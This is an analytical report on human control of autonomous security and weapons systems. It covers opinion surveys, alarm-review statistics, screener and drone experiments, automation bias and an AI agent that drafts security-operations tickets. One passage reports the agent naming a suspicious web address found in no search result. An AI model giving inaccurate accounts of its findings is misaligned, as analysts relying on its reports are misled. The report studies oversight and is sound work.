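A Japanese survey from June 2022 seems to show a preference for human control. In *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, Arai and Matsumoto (2023) asked people to imagine commanding one side in an urban battle. Sending soldiers would cause 210 casualties, including 100 enemy civilians, while sending autonomous weapons would cause 100, none on the commander's own side. Of the 445 people whose answers passed the quality checks, 48.8 per cent would use the autonomous weapons, 24 per cent would not, and the rest found it difficult to decide. The share willing to use remotely operated weapons was higher, at 57.1 per cent, but Arai and Matsumoto did not consider the difference significant.

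The result challenges the idea that people always insist on human control. But the main choice was between soldiers and machines, and the scenario made the machines much less deadly, so many of those who chose them may have just wanted fewer casualties. Some respondents also seem to have misread or disbelieved the scenario. More than a third thought autonomous weapons would increase civilian casualties, which was impossible given the scenario's figures.

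Arai and Matsumoto conclude that public opinion used to be negative and now leans positive, and Biały and colleagues describe the finding as increasing acceptance. But the survey was run only once, and the earlier studies asked different questions, often in other countries. Studies that repeated the same questions found opinion moving the other way. *Adopting AI* (2023) reports that Americans' average support for autonomous weapons fell from 2.20 in 2018 to 2.03 in 2020. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports that support in Switzerland for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18 per cent in early 2022 to 26 per cent in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, with about 1,500 people surveyed each time. The Swiss questions were not about weapons, and both studies ended before the current generation of AI, so it isn't safe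 to assume that either trend has continued.

The evidence is clearer on what could change people's minds. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports an experiment in which 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for an attack on insurgents. Many disliked the autonomous drone at first, but support for it rose quickly when its risk of hitting the wrong target was even slightly lower. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about this risk had much the same effect in each country.

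### Reasons that depend on how well machines perform

If people would accept a more accurate machine, some of their reasons for wanting human control must be about accuracy. *Algorithmic Aversion?* separates contingent concerns, which better technology could remove, from non-contingent ones, which would remain however good the machine became, and the case for human control includes both.

One reason is that a person can read context and intent. The right response to someone at a fence depends on why they are there, which a camera often cannot show. As long as a person can work out the reason better than a machine, the person should decide. Security Management's *From Guards to Guardians*, co-written by an executive at the guarding company Allied Universal, gives an example. At 3.42 on a rainy morning, software flags somebody who keeps approaching a side door and retreating. An analyst watches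 the video, checks the access logs and concludes that the person may just be looking for shelter.

That example is weaker than it looks, because software can also use the video, the weather and the logs, and a current AI model could easily suggest shelter. The same article describes a case where software would do better, in which someone loiters near a warehouse's loading docks every Friday in a different uniform, and no single guard sees enough to notice the pattern. People still have an advantage when nobody recorded the important fact, as with the bus-depot electrician who told only the foreman about a change of shift. Even then, the machine's problem is missing information, and a system that could phone the foreman and understand the answer would remove much of the difficulty. The argument shows that human knowledge should inform the decision, but not that a human must always make it.

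Intruders also try to deceive the system. A trick that fools a program once will probably fool it again, at every site that uses the same program, while a suspicious guard can ask an unexpected question. The Security Executive Council warns that AI can help attackers study and evade intrusion detection, and imitate how a legitimate employee uses an access badge. But people are easy to deceive too. One of the council's respondents said receptionists were not equipped to handle the volume of faked voices and other phone scams. At the depot, an intruder's accomplice could call the operator, imitating the night contact's voice, and say that the figure by the fence is an electrician.

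A human check helps against deception mainly when the person has a separate source of information. If the operator sees only the picture that fooled the software, the same disguise may fool the operator too. A guard on the spot, a second type of sensor or a call back to a known number adds more protection than another look at the screen, and the sensor and the call could work without a human decision.

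The argument from irreversible harm is that every decision-maker will sometimes be wrong, and an injury or a death cannot be undone. Waiting for a person's approval is worthwhile if that person stops some wrong actions without stopping too many right ones. Suppose software proposes to lock the depot's gates on 100 nights and is wrong on ten of them. The operator refuses six of the ten wrong proposals, but also five of the 90 right ones. The check has saved six innocent people from being locked in and let five intruders escape, which is a good result if a wrongful lock-in is the worse mistake.

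If the software improves until only one proposal in 100 is wrong, the same operator can prevent at most one wrongful lock-in and will still let about five intruders go. The case for requiring approval is then much weaker, although a wrongful lock-in is as hard to undo as before. Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm, and some threats may leave no time to ask for approval. But even with very accurate software, a faulty update can cause the same wrong action at hundreds of sites before anyone notices, whereas a guard's misjudgement affects one site.

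### Guards and police make mistakes too

All three arguments assume that a person improves the decision, but people can also judge poorly. Guards tire, miss things and follow stereotypes, and police officers have mistaken harmless objects for guns. Research cited in *Algorithmic Aversion?* suggests that people forgive a human's errors more readily than a machine's, and often reject an algorithm even when it performs better. Some of the preference for human control may therefore come from holding machines to a stricter standard than people.

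Supporters of autonomous weapons add that a machine feels no fear or anger and need not protect itself when it is unsure of a target. This could matter in policing, where an officer who fears for their life may shoot too early. But an officer operating a robot remotely is not in danger either, and *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) lists officer safety among the advantages of remote control. Police can get most of this benefit by keeping officers at a distance, without letting the machine decide whether to shoot.

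Distance may change the decision in other ways. A post on Duck of Minerva about police robots cites research on a standard moral dilemma, in which people were twice as likely to kill one person to save five when they could do it remotely. Whether that is better or worse judgement depends on one's ethics, but it means a pilot a thousand miles away may choose differently from an officer at the scene. Evidence about the officer's judgement therefore does not automatically apply to the pilot.

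Human control does not eliminate bias. *Regulating Police Robots* warns that robots could worsen disparities in police enforcement. An officer who chooses where to send the robot can cause this, and so can software trained on past arrests. Testers can run the software on thousands of cases and compare its errors across groups, which they cannot do with an officer, but this helps only if someone is willing to act on the results.

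This objection refutes the claim that people are generally more accurate judges than machines, but it does not show that a machine should act alone. A person and a machine that make different mistakes could catch some of each other's, and experiments can test whether they do so in practice.

### Reasons that would outlast better machines

Somebody should have to answer for it when a robot wrongly injures a person. A machine cannot, as Shneiderman pointed out, and it would be unfair to blame a human for something they could neither control nor foresee. So if no person controls the robot's action, there may be nobody to hold responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Greater accuracy would make such injuries rarer, but it would not close the gap.

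The best reply is that people further up than the operator can be responsible. *Algorithmic Aversion?* summarises the view that programmers and commanders are accountable if they fail to do what is necessary to prevent harm, much as officers can be for the soldiers under them. In a security company, the manager who sets a gate to lock automatically could likewise answer for that rule, even if no operator approves each use. Accountability therefore requires a person with real power over the system, who may not be the operator who presses "yes". An operator without that power may simply take the blame. If the main aim is to compensate victims, a law that makes the owner pay for every wrongful injury could achieve it without requiring a person to approve each action.

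Promises of accountability do not seem to reassure the public. Some participants in the American experiment were told that the military leadership would be responsible for civilian deaths, but *Algorithmic Aversion?* found no evidence that this raised support for the autonomous drone. People may care less about responsibility than they tell pollsters, or they may doubt that anyone would be punished. Policing Project gives grounds for such doubt. It calls for a moratorium on using robots to deploy force, partly because American police lack effective oversight and have various protections from liability. A human decision-maker makes accountability possible, but courts and supervisors still have to enforce it.

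People may also accept force more readily from an accountable human. Most guards hope that a warning will be enough, so if people are more likely to obey a person, human control could reduce the need for force. The evidence for this is modest. In one experiment that Marcu and colleagues review, people cheated slightly more, and felt less guilty about it, when the authority present was a robot rather than a human. In another, only half of the participants followed a security robot's spoken instructions. Bengtson and colleagues suggest that people on the ground would accept a drone more easily if they knew a human was at the other end.

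Not everyone trusts human authority more, however. Biały and colleagues describe an American study in which people generally preferred human judges to AI ones, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Someone who expects unfair treatment from officials has less reason to want one in charge. Human control also does little to increase acceptance if people cannot see it, and a person looking up at a drone cannot tell whether a pilot or a program is steering. This reason for human control depends on public attitudes, which could change in either direction as people gain experience with the machines.

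The deepest objection to autonomous force is that nobody should suffer serious harm through a process that cannot weigh their case, which requires understanding what the harm would mean for them. On this view, software that classifies someone as a threat treats them as a data point and cannot grasp the value of a life, so it would be wrong to let it use force by itself, even if it made fewer mistakes than a guard. This concern for human dignity was the most common reason Japanese respondents gave for refusing to use autonomous weapons. Arai and Matsumoto report that 48.6 per cent of those who refused chose it, while 29.5 per cent chose responsibility and 12.4 per cent chose technical failure. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found only limited evidence that concern for dignity increases opposition among Americans.

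Critics of the dignity argument can reply that an innocent person would probably prefer whichever process was least likely to hurt them. This reply is strong where the machine is clearly more accurate, because more innocent people would die if humans kept control out of respect for dignity. Critics can also point out that a guard who fires at a shape on a screen, or a drone pilot with two seconds to choose a target, hardly weighs anyone's case. But these hasty decisions show only that people often fail to weigh a case as they should. AI systems can now respond sensibly to a person's explanation, but whether that counts as weighing a case is a philosophical question, which accuracy tests can't settle.

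The standard is easier to meet when the harm is less final than death. Under this argument, the depot's gate may not need a person's approval before it locks, as long as the electrician inside can quickly explain the mistake to someone who can open it.

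## Does a person checking machine alarms make better decisions?

A person who checks a machine's alarms usually removes most of the false ones, along with some of the real ones. Whether this improves decisions depends on how many of each the person removes and on whether a false alarm or a missed threat does more harm. Across hundreds of experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Checking works best on tasks that people already do well without a machine.

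### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a gun detector at a railway station and one of them is armed. The detector detects 95 per cent of guns, so it will probably detect this one. Its false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, so the other 99,999 people will set off about 100 false alarms. On average, 0.95 out of 100.95 alarms will be real, or a little under 1 per cent. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value.

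The share of alarms that are real is this low because so few people are armed. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people carried guns, the same detector would raise 950 real alarms and 99 false ones, so 91 per cent of its alarms would be real. A vendor who tests the detector on equal numbers of armed and unarmed actors can therefore report excellent results, even though more than 99 in 100 alarms at the station are false.

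Now suppose a reviewer looks at the picture that triggered each alarm and either dismisses the alarm or passes it on to the guards. The reviewer passes on 90 per cent of real alarms and 5 per cent of false ones.

| | Detector alone | Detector and reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the guards hear about the armed person | 95% | 85.5% |
| Innocent people the guards stop | About 100 | About 5 |
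| True share of the alarms that reach the guards | Just under 1% | About 15% |

The reviewer saves 95 innocent people from being stopped, but raises the armed person's chance of getting through from 5 to 14.5 per cent. A reviewer who sees only the alarms cannot raise the hit rate, because they never see the guns the detector missed.

Over 1,000 such crowds, the reviewer would let 95 more armed people through and prevent about 95,000 wrongful stops, or 1,000 for each extra armed person missed. That is probably a bad trade if a stop means opening a bag for a guard. It may be a better one if a stop means facing armed police, as it did for a pupil at Kenwood High School near Baltimore in 2025 after software flagged a crisp packet as a gun.

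### When the person and the machine make the same mistakes

The combined hit rate of 85.5 per cent is 0.95 times 0.90, which is correct only if the reviewer passes on 90 per cent of the guns that the detector reports. If the station tested the reviewer separately, on a random set of pictures, it has to assume that the reviewer's judgements are independent of the detector's. This means the reviewer is as likely to recognise a gun the detector found as one it missed, and as likely to misjudge a harmless object that fooled the detector as one that did not.

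This assumption is most likely to cause trouble with harmless objects, because an umbrella handle that looks like a gun barrel to the software may look like one to a person too. Suppose the reviewer misjudges 5 per cent of ordinary pictures but half of those that fooled the detector. The guards then stop 50 innocent people instead of five, and the share of people stopped who actually have a gun falls from 15 per cent to under 2.

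Shared weaknesses reduce the detection of real guns less than one might expect. If the reviewer can recognise 90 per cent of all guns, the combined hit rate must be between 85 and 90 per cent. It is highest when the reviewer and the machine struggle with the same guns, because the reviewer sees only alarms, and being unable to recognise guns the machine has already missed doesn't lower the rate any further.

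A reviewer can raise the hit rate by also watching everyone who sets off no alarm, provided that a report from either the reviewer or the detector is enough to alert the guards. If the two make mistakes independently, the reviewer would catch 90 per cent of the guns the detector missed, for a combined hit rate of 99.5 per cent. The reviewer will add much less if the detector misses the guns that are hardest to see.

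The machine can also change the person's judgement directly. After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or start to dismiss alarms, including true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow the machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. People may act on a false alarm, or overlook a threat because no alarm sounded. A related problem, complacency, is watching a machine too little because it usually works.

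When threats are rare, most alarms are false, so operators learn to distrust them. Operators also learn to stop looking for threats themselves, because the machine is almost always right when it raises no alarm.

### Airport screeners dismiss many correct alarms

The most relevant experiments on security staff come from airports. Explosives detectors for cabin bags draw a red frame around anything in the X-ray image that might be explosive. In most countries, a flagged bag goes straight to a second search, where someone opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. In others, the screener looks at the image first and may dismiss the alarm.

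In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested this kind of checking on 122 professional screeners with simulated bags. The detector had one of three settings, and *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, gives the figures for each.

| Detector setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | True share of alarms | Alarms the screeners followed |
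| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical of machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were true, but they did not always follow the right ones. They followed true alarms more often than false ones, and cleared so many false alarms that the final false alarm rate was about the same in all three settings. But with the typical detector, they dismissed about half of the true alarms for bare explosives, which often look like a harmless lump of organic material. Complete bombs have wires, a battery and a detonator, which screeners learn to spot. Screeners found 79 to 88 per cent of complete bombs in every setting, even when the detector alone found only 21 per cent.

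In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022), the same team, Huegli (previously spelt Hügli), Merks and Schwaninger, made the task harder by hiding bombs inside laptops and other electrical devices. They analysed the results of 98 screeners. One group saw the devices in separate trays and another saw them packed inside bags, both with a detector that found 75 per cent of the bombs. A control group saw the trays without a detector.

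With trays, screeners dismissed 42 per cent of the true alarms and missed 60 per cent of the bombs that set off no alarm. With packed bags, the figures were 54 and 82 per cent. At these rates, the screeners and the detector together found about 54 per cent of the bombs in trays and 39 per cent of those in bags. In both cases, the detector would have found more if nobody could overrule it. With packed bags, the screeners passed on 46 per cent of true alarms and 8 per cent of false ones. If the reviewer at the railway station did as badly, the combined hit rate there would fall to 44 per cent.

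Huegli and colleagues think the screeners missed the unflagged bombs because they relied too much on the detector, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The control group had no detector and found even fewer bombs than the group with trays and a detector, so many of the bombs must have been hard to see. Each screener also saw only four unflagged bombs, so the rates for those bombs are less certain.

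A newer experiment with more recognisable bombs, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, had a much better result. The detector again found 75 per cent of the bombs, but the detector and screeners together found 90 to 93 per cent. The 99 screeners in the analysis were good at telling true alarms from false ones, and they found most of the bombs the detector missed.

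The alarms still did some harm. In two of the three groups, some red frames marked a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. Screeners in these groups missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points. This may be because people stop searching once they have dealt with the frame. If so, an operator who zooms in on a figure the software has outlined at a fence could miss a second person further along.

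Asking staff how much they trust a detector may not reveal how they will use it. In the 2022 experiment, screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire did not correlate significantly with how often they followed alarms or relied on the absence of an alarm.

The team now advises sending every flagged bag to a second search, advice it first gave for detectors whose alarms are mostly false. Screeners could then no longer dismiss an alarm from the X-ray image alone, but a person would still search the bag and get information the image did not contain. The advice suits bag searches because a mistaken search wastes only a few minutes. It would not justify locking someone in automatically because of an equally unreliable alarm.

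### Frequent false alarms can make an aid worse than none

Flying a drone is more like working in a control room than screening bags one at a time is, because drone pilots have to watch for alarms while doing other work. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, inspect targets on the ground and watch gauges for system failures. Some pilots had no alert for the failures, some had a perfect one, and the rest had an unreliable one that tended either to give false alarms or to miss failures.

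When the pilots had little else to do, every group noticed every failure. The results changed when a failure came while they were inspecting a target:

| Alert | Failures noticed | Average response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 11 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 5 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 42% | 23 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 58% | 15 seconds |

Busy pilots were therefore better off with no alert than with an unreliable one. Eye tracking suggested why. Pilots looked at the gauges within 4.5 seconds on average after a perfect alert, but took 16 seconds when the alert was prone to false alarms, then spent several more checking that the failure was real. Pilots whose alert tended to miss failures looked at once when it sounded, but they spent more time watching the gauges between alerts and seemed to find fewer targets on the ground.

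The groups had only about ten pilots each, and each pilot experienced at most ten failures or false alarms, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The difference between the two kinds of unreliable alert was still statistically significant.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, explained this pattern with two kinds of dependence on an alert. Compliance is how readily a person responds when the alert sounds, and reliance is how far the person assumes all is well when it is silent. In two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance. They concluded that compliance and reliance were fairly independent.

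*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a follow-up with 32 students, suggests that conclusion was too simple. Some students experienced 32 false alarms in 80 trials. They became worse at noticing failures and also did worse on a separate steering task while the alert was silent, which suggests that they had stopped trusting its silence as well. When the alert instead missed a similar number of failures, performance suffered less overall.

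Designers usually make alarms sensitive because missing a threat seems much worse than a false alarm. These experiments show how false alarms can lead to missed threats. The experiments are old and used much simpler alerts than today's AI, but the 2020 airport study found a similar loss of compliance among professionals. The 2025 study suggests that a history of false alarms matters less when the person can easily see whether an alarm is true.

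### Who follows bad advice?

Automation bias is harder to measure because an experiment has to separate people who wrongly follow a machine from those who rightly follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly obscured pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion and the person could change their answer. The adviser was randomly assigned to be an AI or a human analyst, thoroughly tested or still in training, and right or wrong.

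People who knew least about AI switched their answer in about 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. This rose to 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and experience, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident. People who were better at the task also switched less often, in 18 per cent of rounds if they got every practice picture right, compared with over 25 per cent if they got none right.

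But the advice was often correct, so a high rate of switching could mean either blind trust or a sensible response to a hard picture.

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all rounds and the comparison group in 9 per cent, including rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the comparison group followed it, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

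The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public treated the two nearly alike. The cadets' military and AI training may explain this, but the experiment did not vary training, and the groups differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the cadets were volunteers who already knew more about AI.

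Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and infer that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure may be too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to change. It covers 1,592 rounds, close to the roughly 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice that the 702 members of the public would have had in total.

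Rejecting a machine's correct output can still be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane.

Greater accuracy does not solve automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators may therefore be less prepared for the mistakes that a better detector still makes.

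### When the combination does better

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the task was to choose among set options, as a person does when checking an alarm, the combination did worse than the better one alone by 0.27.

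The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right only 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers.

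The likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong. The airport experiments fit this explanation, since screeners made better decisions than the detector alone when they could recognise the bombs and worse decisions when they couldn't.

Most of those experiments used older AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) updated the work with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers, so some errors are likely. Even so, two separate sets of studies gave similar results,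 so the shortfall is probably not limited to older AI.

As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and a person who repeats its work will more often make the result worse. Dividing the work may be better. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could explain the difference. The bus depot already divides some of the work, since the software classifies the figure and the operator rings the night contact.

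These averages also treat "better" as a higher score on whatever each experiment measured, but a security check may have a different purpose. The reviewer at the railway station does very well if judged by total errors, which fall from about 100 to about five, but fails if judged by hit rate.

### How closely the experiments resemble the job

The airport studies come closest to real conditions because they tested working screeners with realistic images and the 15-second limit that many airports use. But threats appeared in 24 per cent of the images in the 2025 experiment, compared with 2 to 4 per cent at real checkpoints. Most of the threats at real checkpoints are tests, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag or an inspector carries a fake weapon through.

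This difference probably makes the laboratory results too optimistic. Simulated explosives appear in only about 1 to 2 per cent of checkpoint images. At that rate, 4 to 8 per cent of the alarms from the typical detector in the 2020 study would be correct, instead of 30 per cent. If screeners follow alarms about as often as the alarms are correct, they would dismiss many more of the real ones. Other research has found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. However, newer detectors that use computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image of the bag, may raise fewer false alarms.

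Control-room operators differ from screeners in other ways. They can zoom in, replay the video, send a drone or call someone, so they have a better chance of catching a mistake than a person with a single still image. But they may be handling several incidents at once, like the busy drone pilots, and they know someone could die or they could lose their job if they ignore a real alarm. None of these experiments tested that kind of pressure.

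The studies also differ from a control room in the feedback people get. The screeners, pilots and students all practised first, and most learned during practice which alarms were true. A control-room operator who dismisses a real intruder as a fox may never find out. Airports partly correct for this with their test images, but the operator at the bus depot has nothing similar unless the company occasionally stages a break-in.

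## How can AI take over routine alert work without taking the decisions?

AI can look up the facts behind an alert and draft the report while a person decides what the alert means and what to do about it. Analysts in at least one cyber operations centre already work this way. They often strike out the action the software recommends, but they never overturned its finding that an alert was harmless. In many centres, other software also removes alerts before anyone sees them. Machines are therefore most likely to take over decisions to do nothing about an alert.

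### The work of an alert desk

Researchers have studied AI assistance more closely in cyber operations centres than in physical control rooms. Detection software monitors a computer network much as sensors monitor the bus depot's fence. It raises an alert when something matches a rule, such as a computer contacting an address known for spreading malicious software. An analyst, the cyber counterpart of the security operator, must then find out whether the alert indicates a real attack, record the answer in a ticket and pass anything serious to a more senior colleague.

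*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes routine alert work at a large American university, where two of the researchers took shifts as analysts during a 14-month study. For a typical alert, the analyst checked the outside address with services that rate addresses, searched the logs for the internal address that had contacted it, found which device was using that internal address at the time, and looked up the device's owner. Each system had its own screen, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. Judging whether the event was an intrusion took only a small part of the time.

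Most security alerts are set off by harmless events. At one large organisation, real attacks caused only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts, according to a measurement cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 core studies. The survey also reports that analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) said constant false alarms made their decisions worse.

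Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and judgement that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. Tired analysts skim for the highest severity ratings or write rules that silence whole classes of alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them, so a team without AI also leaves many alerts unexamined.

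### From raw alerts to a proposed response

Software can help at every step from the raw alert to the response, but the choice it leaves the analyst differs at each one.

| Step | What the software does | What the analyst can still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | Removes alerts that resemble past false alarms | Nothing, unless someone checks the removed alerts |
| Ranking | Orders the rest by severity and by the importance of the computer involved | Which alerts to open, and when to stop |
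| Grouping | Joins alerts that may belong to one attack | Whether they belong together |
| Gathering context | Looks up addresses, devices, owners and earlier alerts | Whether to look further |
| Drafting | Writes an account of the event and a verdict | Whether the verdict is right |
| Proposing a response | Suggests, for example, blocking an address | Whether to do it |

Grouping alerts matters because an attack often consists of events that look minor on their own. For example, someone opens a fraudulent email, their account logs in from a new computer, and that computer later uploads a large file. Software can link the three alerts by their timing and the shared account, so the analyst can investigate them as one incident.

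Grouping also saves labour. In a system called DeepCASE, analysts label a cluster of similar event sequences once instead of labelling each alert in it. Ndichu and colleagues report that this cut the workload by about 90 per cent in the developers' tests. The analyst still decides, but one wrong label can dismiss every alert in the cluster.

AI agents, programs built on a language model that can use other software, increasingly handle the later steps. The university's agent, called the Companion, reads a ticket, works out what information is missing, queries the right system and repeats this until it can write a report. It can only read data, so it cannot close a ticket, disable an account or change anything else. A failed investigation therefore wastes time but does no direct harm. The analyst decides what to do after the Companion has drafted the report.

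### From explaining commands to giving verdicts

In early use of language models, analysts still reached the verdict themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31 per cent of the queries, analysts wanted to understand, analyse or write computer commands, often with a simple question such as "what does this do?". Another 22 per cent were about writing or improving text, such as an incident description. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while most sent only a few.

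Only 4 per cent of requests were for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, according to CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency behind the analysis. CSIRO concludes that analysts preferred evidence that helped them decide for themselves. That may be true, but GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so asking it for a verdict would have made little sense.

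The Companion had the access that GPT-4 lacked, and it gave a verdict on every ticket. Six experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the study, and Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets. The analysts reused some or all of the text on 91 per cent of the tickets, agreed with the verdict on 67 per cent and kept the recommended action on 69 per cent. They deleted the recommended action on the other 34 tickets but usually kept most of the investigation behind it.

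Many disagreements arose because analysts had local knowledge that the software lacked, as with the electrician's change of shift at the depot. The Companion was uncertain about 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved alerts about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The service generally looks suspicious, but students at this university often set it up on their own devices. A manager in another study had a similar problem with a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft.

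Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. Its text reported search results correctly, but they could not tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the search. The researchers then made the system attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted, which analysts could check at a glance. Use grew to 48 per cent of all the centre's tickets in the last four weeks measured, though other changes and growing familiarity may also have helped. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90 per cent of the later tickets.

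Analysts could also rewrite the instructions that set the order of the search, the layout of the report and when to abandon a line of inquiry. They reused more of the drafts produced under their own instructions, with a median text match of 98 per cent, against 70 per cent under the original ones. This is the directability that Klein and colleagues wanted from a machine teammate. But an analyst who tells the software to stop looking too soon could build that shortcut into every investigation.

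The time savings are less certain than the reuse. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three main users saved 30 to 50 per cent of their time, but they had only the analysts' guesses of how long tickets took by hand. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and guessed 15 minutes without help. Another took 20.6 minutes, longer than the 8 minutes that analyst had guessed for a routine ticket by hand and at the low end of the guess for complex ones. The measured times included interruptions, so the real savings could be larger.

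### Nobody overturned a "benign" verdict

The analysts changed 36 of the 108 verdicts, making 34 less serious and only two more serious. In all seven outright conflicts, the Companion had labeled the event malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The analysts agreed with all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts.

All 38 alerts may well have been harmless, since most alerts are. But nobody independently investigated them again, so an attack could have been missed despite the agreement. Analysts who get a warning look for an innocent explanation. If the draft already contains one, a busy analyst has less reason to look further, even though missing an attack is usually a worse mistake than raising a false alarm.

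Banstola and colleagues found some signs of vigilance in the tickets. In one case, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered the error by asking where the address came from. But analysts sent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. On 26 tickets they deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain, so a colleague reading the report later would not know that the evidence had once seemed inconclusive.

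Practitioners elsewhere fear this kind of drift. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers. The interviewees rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks of using language models, and a few admitted that they did not always check the output. One manager said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Another described how people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it.

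Most interviewees wanted the models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. The Companion already did this. It rated 70 tickets as malicious or uncertain, and the analysts left only 37 in those categories. This approach prevents some missed attacks, but frequent false alarms can lead people to miss real threats, as they did in the drone experiments.

Another option is for the software to give no verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information to examine and shows evidence for and against each type of attack. The person then classifies the event. In a test with 13 people who were not security analysts, the assistant improved accuracy by 21.1 per cent and cut the time by 24 per cent. The test was small and the assistant had learned from simulated analysts, so the result may not hold in real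 security work. The assistant also still influences the decision, because people are less likely to open information it has not suggested.

### Most research automates, and little of it reaches a working desk

Ndichu and colleagues sorted 87 studies by the role left to people. In 55, the software screened alerts without human feedback while it ran. In 25, it gave information to an analyst, who made the decision. Only seven had the person and the software adapt to each other. Software for grouping alerts was automatic in 29 of 30 studies.

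Even seven may be too high a count, because it includes the GPT-4 trial at eSentire, in which analysts asked the model questions but the model did not learn from their work. Hardly any of this research therefore shows the mutual adjustment that defines human-machine teaming.

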